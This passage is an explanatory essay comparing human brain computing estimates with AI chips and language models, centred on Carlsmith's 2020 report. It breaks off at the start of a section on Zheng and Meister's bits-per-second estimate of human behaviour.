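# Comparing the computing capacity of human brains and AI systems, and what the comparisons measure

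## What is being compared when a brain is set against a computer?

Brains and computers both turn input signals into outputs, and researchers have long tried to measure both on one scale. Some count arithmetic operations per second, while others count bits of information per second or the words each can produce in a given time. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the foundation then named Open Philanthropy, lists estimates dating back to 1958, when the mathematician John von Neumann estimated that the brain's nerve cells together carry about 10¹¹ bits per second.

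People usually compare brains with computers to learn how capable an AI system is, when one will match a person, or, more recently, how well one could persuade people. Whether they can answer these questions from a computing rate depends on what the rate counts.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre called the axon carries the neuron's own signal away. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain a voltage across it. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon.

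At the end of the axon, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions between neurons. There it can release chemicals that cross a thin gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The synaptic weight is a single number that summarises how strongly, and in which direction, a spike through that synapse changes this voltage. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, which is one of the ways a brain learns.

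The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that a sample this small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found, of five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion. An error of this size hardly matters in comparisons that span many powers of ten. The brain has far more synapses than neurons. *Brain performance in TEPS*, an estimate by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or two to four thousand per neuron.

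Knowing a brain's parts is not enough to know what they compute. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Brains also signal in ways left out of the simple account, such as through chemicals that diffuse across groups of neurons and through direct electrical junctions between cells. Any figure for the brain's "operations per second" therefore depends on a choice about which of these events to count as operations and how many operations each one is worth.

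### Chips and language models

The chips that run AI systems mostly multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results. They store the numbers in floating-point form, as a set of digits and a scale, like scientific notation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two such numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

A language model is a very large formula whose constants, called parameters, are set during training. Software cuts a text into tokens, units that average about four characters in English. It turns the tokens into lists of numbers, multiplies those lists by the parameters in layer after layer, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and it takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition.

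Training a language model takes far more computation than generating a token with it. During training, the model predicts text whose continuation the software already has, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter to reduce the error. This takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of training text. Using that rule, Patel and Singh (2026) estimate in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that training Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The finished model uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate one token, so the same amount of computation could generate about 45 trillion tokens. Training compute is a total, in FLOP, whereas the speed of a chip, or the supposed speed of a brain, is a rate, in FLOP/s. A brain's speed therefore can't be compared directly with a model's training compute.

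Parameters resemble synaptic weights, since each sets how strongly one unit acts on another. A model's parameter count is therefore better compared with the brain's synapse count than with its neuron count. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters, about twice the number of neurons in a human brain, but the brain has a thousand or more synapses for each of those parameters. The resemblance is partial, because synaptic weights change while the brain works, whereas ordinary inference leaves a model's parameters unchanged.

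### Seven different quantities

Computing power has several dimensions, and brain comparisons often treat them as one. The table lists seven. Most of its figures for a current chip come from NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI processors, and describe the company's Rubin chip. The table follows Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) in distinguishing two kinds of delay, the wait for the first token of an answer and the wait for the last.

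| Quantity | What it counts | AI chip or model | Brain or person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | FLOP/s | 4 × 10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision (NVIDIA) | no direct count, only estimates |
| Memory | bytes held | 288 gigabytes (NVIDIA) | 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each with a weight (AI Impacts) |
| Bandwidth | data moved per second | 19.2 terabytes per second (NVIDIA) | 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second (AI Impacts) |
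| Delay | seconds of waiting | time to first token, time to last token | time to react, time to finish |
| Energy use | watts | up to 700 for one H100, an older chip (NVIDIA) | about 20 (Carlsmith) |
| Information rate | bits per second | depends on the text and on what the receiver expects | about 10 for behaviour, on one much-quoted estimate |
| Writing rate | words or tokens per second | depends on the model, the chip and the number of users | speed of speech or typing |

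The first five rows describe hardware, and the ratio between brain and chip changes from one row to the next. Carlsmith's best guess is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and a quarter of one Rubin chip can supply that. Storing a weight for every synapse would fill between 1,250 and 2,200 Rubin chips if each weight took two bytes, the size of a parameter in a typical 16-bit model. The two-byte figure is illustrative, and a real simulation may need far more. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of his simulated brain, and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

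Even the FLOP/s row has no single value for a given chip, because the rate depends on the precision of the numbers. NVIDIA rates the Rubin chip at 33 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and 35 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers, about a thousand times as many. A claim that some machine "exceeds the brain in FLOP/s" therefore means little without the precision.

Information rate and writing rate both measure output, but they differ from each other as much as they differ from FLOP/s. A bit, in the mathematician Claude Shannon's sense, is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. If someone reports each toss of a fair coin, "Heads" carries one bit, and so does "The coin has come up heads", which has six times as many words. The number of bits depends on which alternatives the receiver had in mind beforehand, so an information rate is meaningless without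 a stated set of alternatives. A writing rate doesn't depend on such a set because it is only a count of words or tokens over time.

### A chip that waits for its data

Manufacturers advertise peak FLOP/s, the rate a chip would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. Suppose one Rubin chip runs Llama 3 70B for one user. At two bytes each, the model's 70 billion parameters occupy 140 gigabytes, which fits in the chip's memory. To produce each token, the chip must move all the parameters from memory to its arithmetic units. At the chip's memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, that takes 7.3 milliseconds, so the chip can produce at most about 137 tokens per second, whatever its peak FLOP/s.

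Generating those 137 tokens takes 1.9 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, about half of one per cent of the 4 × 10¹⁵ that the chip could perform in the same second according to its headline figure. The arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the time. If arithmetic were the only limit, the chip would generate more than 28,000 tokens per second.

The half per cent figure applies when the chip is writing an answer for one user at a time. A provider that serves a hundred people at once can load each parameter once for all their conversations, which keeps far more of the arithmetic units busy. Reading a prompt also uses the chip better than writing an answer, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens together. The gain from batching users together is limited because, as Patel and Singh explain, each conversation has its own store of intermediate results, which the chip must fetch again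 for every new token, however many users share the machine.

Real systems can fall short of the memory limit too. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, a preprint from a single author at a company, Chen (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user on four NVIDIA chips. With one of the models and a short context, the L4 reached 81 per cent of the speed that its memory bandwidth allows, while the H100 reached only 27 per cent. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but generated text less than four times as fast. Chen attributes the gap to the fixed time that the host processor spends launching each small step of the calculation. Removing most of that overhead made the H100 1.26 times as fast, which would raise its 27 per cent to about 34 and leaves much of the shortfall unexplained.

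The gap between how fast chips compute and how fast they can move data has grown. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit FLOP/s of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Moving data also uses more energy than computing with it. Patel and Singh put one fetch from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. Brains may face a similar constraint. AI Impacts estimates that the brain uses at least a tenth of its energy for communication, and argues that operations per second may therefore be the wrong thing to compare.

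### Capacity, performance and capability

Hardware capacity is the most a physical system can provide in operations per second, memory and rate of data movement. Performance is what a system did on a particular occasion, such as the tokens it wrote or the score it got. Capability is what a system can achieve on a defined task under stated conditions. Performance is imperfect evidence of capability, since a person may be tired and a model may have received a poor instruction or too little time.

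Every rate in the table can stay the same or rise while a model loses its capability. If someone shuffled the 70 billion parameters of Llama 3 at random and ran the result on the same Rubin chip, the chip would still perform as many operations per second, move as many bytes, write as many tokens and draw about the same power, but the output would be useless gibberish. The model's information rate might even rise, because gibberish is harder to predict than English.

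The problem with reading a computing rate such as FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) as a measure of intelligence is one of construct validity, the psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A figure with high construct validity rises when the ability rises, stays the same when only something else changes, and agrees with other good tests of the same ability. Validity depends on how a figure is interpreted, so a number that is sound for one purpose can be worthless for another. FLOP/s is an excellent measure of how fast a chip does arithmetic, but we need separate evidence to use it as a measure of reasoning or the power to persuade.

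### Three inferences and how each could fail

Some arguments infer cognitive ability or persuasive power from operations per second or bits per second. Each inference can be read in three ways. The rate may be necessary, so that no system below some level has the ability. A single able system with a low rate would refute this. The rate may instead be sufficient, so that every system above some level has the ability, which a single incapable system with a high rate would refute. Or systems with higher rates may merely tend to have more of the ability, perhaps because some other factor drives both. Testing this correlation requires many systems, since one exception doesn't refute it.

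A given number of FLOP/s does not guarantee ability, since a trained model with its weights shuffled still performs as many FLOP/s but no longer works. Carlsmith instead asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given sufficient memory and bandwidth and suitable software, which may be very hard to create. Studying the brain alone can't show that this many are necessary. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river, which shows that so many bricks are enough but not the smallest number that would do. If the bridge is made of steel, it isn't even clear how many bricks it is "equivalent" to. The most plausible claim is that computing power correlates with ability, but developers that spend more on computation usually spend more on data and engineers too, which makes the effect of computation hard to isolate.

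A system cannot do a task that requires more bits per second than it can produce. The case that a high bit rate is enough to make a system good at a task seems much weaker. In a chess position with 32 legal moves, naming one of them conveys five bits if all were equally likely beforehand. A beginner who picks at random conveys the five bits in a second. A grandmaster who thinks for half an hour conveys five at most, and fewer if the audience could guess the move. Bits measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how good the choice is. Bit rate and ability could still be correlated across people or across models, but finding out would require comparing them on the same task with the same set of alternatives.

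**From either rate to persuasive power.** Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, so the outcome depends on both parties, and measurements of the persuader's hardware describe at most one of them. Some communication is necessary, though a single sentence may be enough. A high rate would be sufficient only if a fast enough machine could persuade anyone, however slowly they read and however firmly they hold their view. The claim worth testing is that persuasive power correlates with either rate, and experiments can also test for causation. Experimenters can randomly assign people to models trained with different amounts of compute, or to the same model writing at different rates, and measure how far each group's opinions move relative to a control group. No comparable experiment can increase a brain's FLOP/s and measure the effect on its abilities.

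## How many operations per second would match a brain?

Estimates of the FLOP/s needed to do what a human brain does run from 10¹² to 10²⁸, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to reproduce, and very little from uncertainty about how many neurons or synapses the brain has.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried to narrow the range with four methods. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a brain can, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The computer can work differently from a brain, because only the inputs and outputs count. Carlsmith also assumes that it has enough memory and never waits for data.

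### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which multiplies the number of events per second that matter to the brain's performance by the FLOP needed to model each one. He concentrates on signals between cells, because a process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

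The estimate multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the average rate at which spikes reach them. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and many older estimates used an average of about that rate. Carlsmith thinks this is far too high, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that sustaining an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and put the true average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

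The last factor is the cost of modelling one such event. On the simplest account, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synaptic weight, and a computer can reproduce that with one addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since most estimates of a synapse's precision are around five bits or fewer. Real synapses are more complicated. They release their chemicals with a certain probability, and the channels that they open take time to close again. Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate allows 40 FLOP per spike for the second of these effects, and Carlsmith sets his upper figure at 100 to leave some room. The two ends of the range are then:

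- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Learning also requires computation, because synaptic weights change with experience. Nobody knows what learning rule the brain follows, but Carlsmith found that most of the candidates he examined would fit within the same 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Gradient descent, the method that trains most AI models, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network, and three of the experts he interviewed favoured a similar figure for the brain. Some of the brain's changes are also very slow. In one study of adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small outgrowths that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks, so even an elaborate model of this process would add little computation per second.

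Carlsmith adds nothing for the brain's other forms of signalling, such as diffusing chemicals, electrical junctions and the activity of non-neuronal cells. Each seemed to him slower, less precise, less common or less clearly useful than ordinary spikes. This is one of the weaker steps, since he admits that he is largely deferring to what neuroscientists usually emphasise, and that their emphasis may reflect old assumptions or the limits of their instruments.

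The resulting range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s depends heavily on when a synapse's operations are counted. Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one update per millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at a single FLOP per update. The two methods give answers that differ by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 for the same biology.

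The method could also give an estimate that is far too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying it to a chip whose speed is public. The V100, an older NVIDIA chip, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. The error comes from counting at the level of transistors, and nobody yet knows whether synapses are the right level at which to count in a brain. Some evidence suggests that they are too low a level. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. This may mean that many neurons carry the same information to protect against noise, a duplication that a digital computer wouldn't need.

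### How complicated is one neuron?

The total also has to include the computation that determines when each neuron fires. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, but a model of a neuron may need updating every millisecond, while the average synapse receives a spike at most once per second. The more frequent updates would offset the smaller number of neurons, so this computation may not be negligible. How much it adds depends on how detailed the model of each neuron has to be, and Carlsmith compares several models.

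| Model of one neuron | FLOP per update | Interval between updates | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as used in AI models | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many patterns of spiking | 13 | 1 millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ |
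| Seven-layer neural network (Beniaguev and colleagues) | about 2 × 10⁷ | 1 millisecond | about 2 × 10²¹ |

The jump to the last row comes from a 2020 preprint by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a single cortical neuron. The simulated neuron received random inputs through 1,278 synapses, and the network had to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. Doing this accurately took seven layers, each with 128 channels. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This suggests that most of the difficulty came from how NMDA receptors make inputs on the same dendrite interact.

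The larger network performs about ten million multiplications and as many additions to predict one millisecond of the cell's activity, which is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron. If every neuron in the brain needed such a network, the total would be 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

Carlsmith takes this as a sign that simple models may be missing something, but he doesn't think it is strong evidence for so high a number. Beniaguev and colleagues expect that a smaller network could do the job, so their figure is an upper bound on the cell's complexity. Their network also had to reproduce the voltage and the timing of each spike with a precision that the brain's tasks may not require. An object can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work.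 Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a living cortical neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits, which would address this last objection. If a single cell could learn the task, that would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that one could.

Dario Amodei, another of the foundation's advisers at the time, offered a general argument that dendrites can't add much to the FLOP count. A simple model neuron might add up 1,000 inputs and then apply one nonlinear function, such as a threshold, that takes ten FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. The inputs could instead be divided among ten dendritic branches, each of which sums 100 inputs and applies its own function before passing the result on. The neuron could then perform more interesting calculations,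 but the total would be only 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these functions than there are inputs, so the total can rise by at most a factor of about eleven.

The tree argument holds for a model that processes every input at every step, but Carlsmith's own estimate counts operations only when a spike arrives. If a neuron has 1,000 synapses and each receives one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, and processing it takes one FLOP. Recalculating 100 branches in that millisecond would multiply the computation by at least 100. The tree argument therefore supports the mechanistic range only if a computer can skip inactive branches or update them less often.

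Direct evidence about neurons is mixed. In a review of simplified models, Naud and Gerstner reported that the models predicted between 60 and 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. But the neurons were in a dish, and the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. Moore and colleagues, by contrast, recorded from dendrites in living animals and found that the dendrites produced spikes five to ten times as often as the cell bodies did. Spikes use scarce energy, so the dendritic ones presumably do something useful, but we can't infer from this how many FLOP it would take to reproduce what they do.

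Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Some experts start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that a simplification loses nothing important. To satisfy either side, someone would have to show that a model neuron can replace a real one in a circuit without impairing the circuit's function, but neuroscientists don't know the function of most of the brain's circuits.

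### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method avoids this problem by starting with a part of the brain whose job researchers think they understand. They find out how much computing power a machine needs to do the same job, then scale that figure up to the whole brain.

The best-known example is the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain through the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on one small patch of the visual field, and that the retina's job is to detect edges and movement in that patch. In his experience with robot vision, one such detection took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections per second, because people can't tell individual images apart when they come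 faster than that. The retina's total is therefore:

1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

Moravec estimated that the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, rounded the ratio up to 100,000, and arrived at 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Both steps can be questioned. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, and adjust to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Two groups later trained neural networks to predict when the cells that feed the optic nerve would fire in response to natural images, one using salamander retinas and the other primate retinas. Scaled up to a million cells, their networks would need 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

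Carlsmith doubts that the functions missing from Moravec's list could explain such a large gap. Part of the gap may come from the difference between doing the retina's job and predicting its exact spikes. Another part may come from the researchers' choice of network size, since nobody has shown that such large networks are necessary.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty. Even estimates of the retina's weight differ, with Moravec using 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar giving 0.4. Scaling by the number of neurons gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and scaling by synapses gives 100,000 to a million. Depending on this choice, Moravec's starting figure implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain, and the figures from the neural networks imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain, because it changes less with experience and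 its signals flow almost entirely in one direction.

Carlsmith tried the same approach with the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that was efficient by the standards of 2020, uses about 10⁹ FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images per second, and running the classifier at that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to a whole brain, Carlsmith's middle case assumes that the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain's, and that the classifier would need 100 times the computation to be as good as a person. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and his other cases run from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

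He calls these inputs "very made-up", and one of them may not even have a true value. He compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear what would make even a seemingly safe lower bound of a millionth right or wrong. He takes the exercise as, at most, weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

### What 20 watts can pay for

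We can use physics to reason about the brain without knowing how it works. Landauer's principle (1961) gives the minimum energy a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information. Erasing a bit reduces the number of states the computer could be in, which lowers its entropy. Total entropy can't fall, so the computer must raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much, which it does by releasing heat. The minimum is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins.

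At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvins, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The true limit is probably somewhat lower, because an estimated 40 per cent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling.

Converting this to FLOP/s requires assuming how many bits one operation erases. A standard operation takes in two numbers and outputs one of the same length, so an 8-bit operation erases at least eight bits. An ideal computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could then perform about 10²¹ such operations per second. In real chips' circuits, an 8-bit multiplication erases about 512 bits along the way, which lowers the limit to about 10¹⁹ per second.

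These figures would be a firm upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain if the brain worked by performing standard FLOP, but it may not. In principle, a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, which allow the inputs to be recovered from the outputs and so erase nothing. A brain that used many such steps could do far more computation than we would infer from the number of bits it erases. Treating the figures as a limit therefore requires assuming that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation. Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted, Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, seemed to expect both assumptions to hold. At least one other expert thought it possible that some of the brain's processes are nearly reversible.

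Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy for each bit they handle. If that ratio held for the brain's whole energy budget, 20 watts would support roughly 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. This overlaps with the mechanistic range, but it counts bits rather than FLOP, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

### From data traffic to arithmetic

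Carlsmith's remaining method starts from how fast the brain moves information around. Engineers try to balance a computer's capacity for arithmetic against its capacity for moving information, since a surplus of either is wasted. If the brain strikes a similar balance, the speed at which it moves information should give some indication of its computing capacity.

AI Impacts measures the brain's traffic in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The TEPS benchmark times how fast a computer can search a large random graph, which is a set of points joined by lines called edges. If each neuron is a point and each synapse is an edge, then each spike through a synapse traverses one edge. On this basis, AI Impacts estimates the brain's traffic at 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Among eight supercomputers it examined, the typical machine had 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio, the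 brain's traffic corresponds to 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

This estimate is only partly independent of the mechanistic method, because both start with the number of spikes through synapses per second. Carlsmith multiplies that number by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, a range based on an account of what a synapse does. The supercomputer-based estimate multiplies it by about 530 FLOP per edge. That ratio reflects how engineers built eight machines, and AI Impacts hasn't investigated whether it applies to brains.

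A different comparison of traffic gives a much lower answer. Carlsmith's summary of his findings, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), reports a loose estimate by Christiano that the brain can move information no better than a single V100 GPU. If the brain is no better at arithmetic either, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less would be enough to match it. Carlsmith hasn't checked either estimate in detail and gives this method little weight.

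### "Enough" is not "equivalent"

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance with the right software, which he warns could be very hard to produce. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at less than 10 per cent. These probabilities are his own judgements, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. "More likely than not" allows for a nearly 50 per cent chance that 10¹⁵ is too little, and the two thresholds differ by a factor of a million.

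People often shorten this to the claim that the brain "runs at" 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is a different claim and probably a meaningless one. A chip multiplies two 32-bit numbers, each up to ten digits long, in a single FLOP. Most people would need several minutes to do this with pencil and paper, so their speed is far below one FLOP/s. But a computer might need many trillions of FLOP/s to follow a conversation in a noisy room as well as a person can. The brain's equivalent in FLOP/s therefore depends on the task and on whether the brain is imitating the computer or the computer is imitating the brain.

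Carlsmith separates four things people might mean by matching a brain. The first is the smallest number of FLOP/s that could perform the brain's tasks by any method. The second is the number needed to perform them in a brain-like way, which requires specifying how close the resemblance must be. The third is the number needed by programs that engineers could realistically find or train. These programs may be much larger than the most efficient one possible in principle. The fourth is a rating of the brain as if it were a computer, by analogy with a computer's clock and processors. He finds problems with all four, so he asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks.

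Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked a question of the second kind in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. They estimated the cost at many levels of detail. Participants at a workshop on the subject considered three of these levels most plausible:

- a network of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
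- the electrical behaviour of each part of each cell, at 10²² FLOP/s
- the chemistry of the cells' metabolism as well, at 10²⁵ FLOP/s

The lowest of these, 10¹⁸, is still 1,000 times Carlsmith's best guess, mostly because of how often the simulation updates each synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom's method updates each synapse about 1,000 times per second, while Carlsmith counts operations only when a spike arrives, which happens at most once per second. Carlsmith also suspects that the 10¹⁸ figure is inconsistent with the rest of Sandberg and Bostrom's table, where the method would give 10¹⁹ (10¹⁵ synapses × 10 FLOP per update × 1,000 updates per second).

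The two higher levels require more computation because each neuron becomes a collection of many small compartments, with more quantities to track in each. There is no natural level of detail at which to stop, and the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's table range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model that averages over groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules. An emulation may well need more detail than a machine that merely performs the same tasks, because it has to preserve what is particular to one brain. The workshop's preference for the middle of the table came from an informal poll, and Carlsmith points out that the people who attended were not a random sample of experts.

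### Where current machines fall on the scale

When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, ten times the low end of his mechanistic range. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the high end. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin chip at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. The table shows how many Rubin chips would supply each estimate if they always ran at that peak rate, and the assumption that most affects each estimate.

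| Estimate | FLOP/s | Rubin chips needed | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina, scaled by weight | 10¹⁴ | 1/40 | the retina only detects edges and movement |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | 1/4 | simple models of neurons are good enough |
| Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | 1/400 to 25 | a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives |
| AI Impacts' conversion from TEPS | 9 × 10¹⁵–3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2 to 84 | brains balance traffic and arithmetic as supercomputers do |
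| Neural networks of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ | 2.5 to 25,000 | exact spikes matter, and the networks are no larger than necessary |
| Emulation with spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 250 | every synapse needs constant updating |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 500,000 | no smaller network would do |
| Emulation of electrical behaviour | 10²² | 2.5 million | the parts of each cell matter separately |
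| Emulation of metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2.5 billion | the cell's chemistry matters too |

A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 Rubin chips would have a peak of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is 400,000 times Carlsmith's best guess and exceeds every estimate in the table except the last three. It is 40% of the 10²¹ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably the most needed to match a brain.

These chip counts depend on the numerical precision of the operations. Carlsmith had something like 8-bit operations in mind, so the 16-bit figure used here, if anything, understates the chip's capacity.

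Memory and data movement, on the other hand, increase the hardware needed to match a brain. A quarter of a Rubin chip may supply enough arithmetic, but it couldn't hold the brain's synaptic weights, and a chip runs far below its peak rate when it has to wait for data. Carlsmith assumes away both problems, so his estimates can't show that any particular machine could do a brain's work.

If simple models of neurons capture what matters, a lack of computing power isn't what keeps today's computers from doing everything people can do. If each neuron is as complicated as Beniaguev and colleagues' network suggests, that lack might still be the obstacle. Either way, dividing a data centre's FLOP/s by 10¹⁵ doesn't give a number of minds, because 10¹⁵ is an estimate of how much computation would be enough for the right software, whatever software the data centre is actually running.

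The estimates also leave out what it takes to train the right software. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing about five million games against itself. Even if one chip could run a system as capable as a person, creating that system might require a data centre, a lot of data and a training method that works.

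## How much information passes through a person, and through a language model?

Any estimate of the brain's operations per second depends on which events in the brain are counted as operations. An information rate avoids that choice because an observer can calculate it from a person's behaviour. The best-known figure comes from Zheng and Meister (2024), who reviewed measurements from most of the past century in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second.

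Meister explains the rate by asking how many different things a person could do in the next second (*Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, The Transmitter's interview with both researchers). A fast typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely strings takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

### Where the 10 and the 10⁹ come from

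Zheng and Meister's main example is a typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words per minute, with five characters to a word:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

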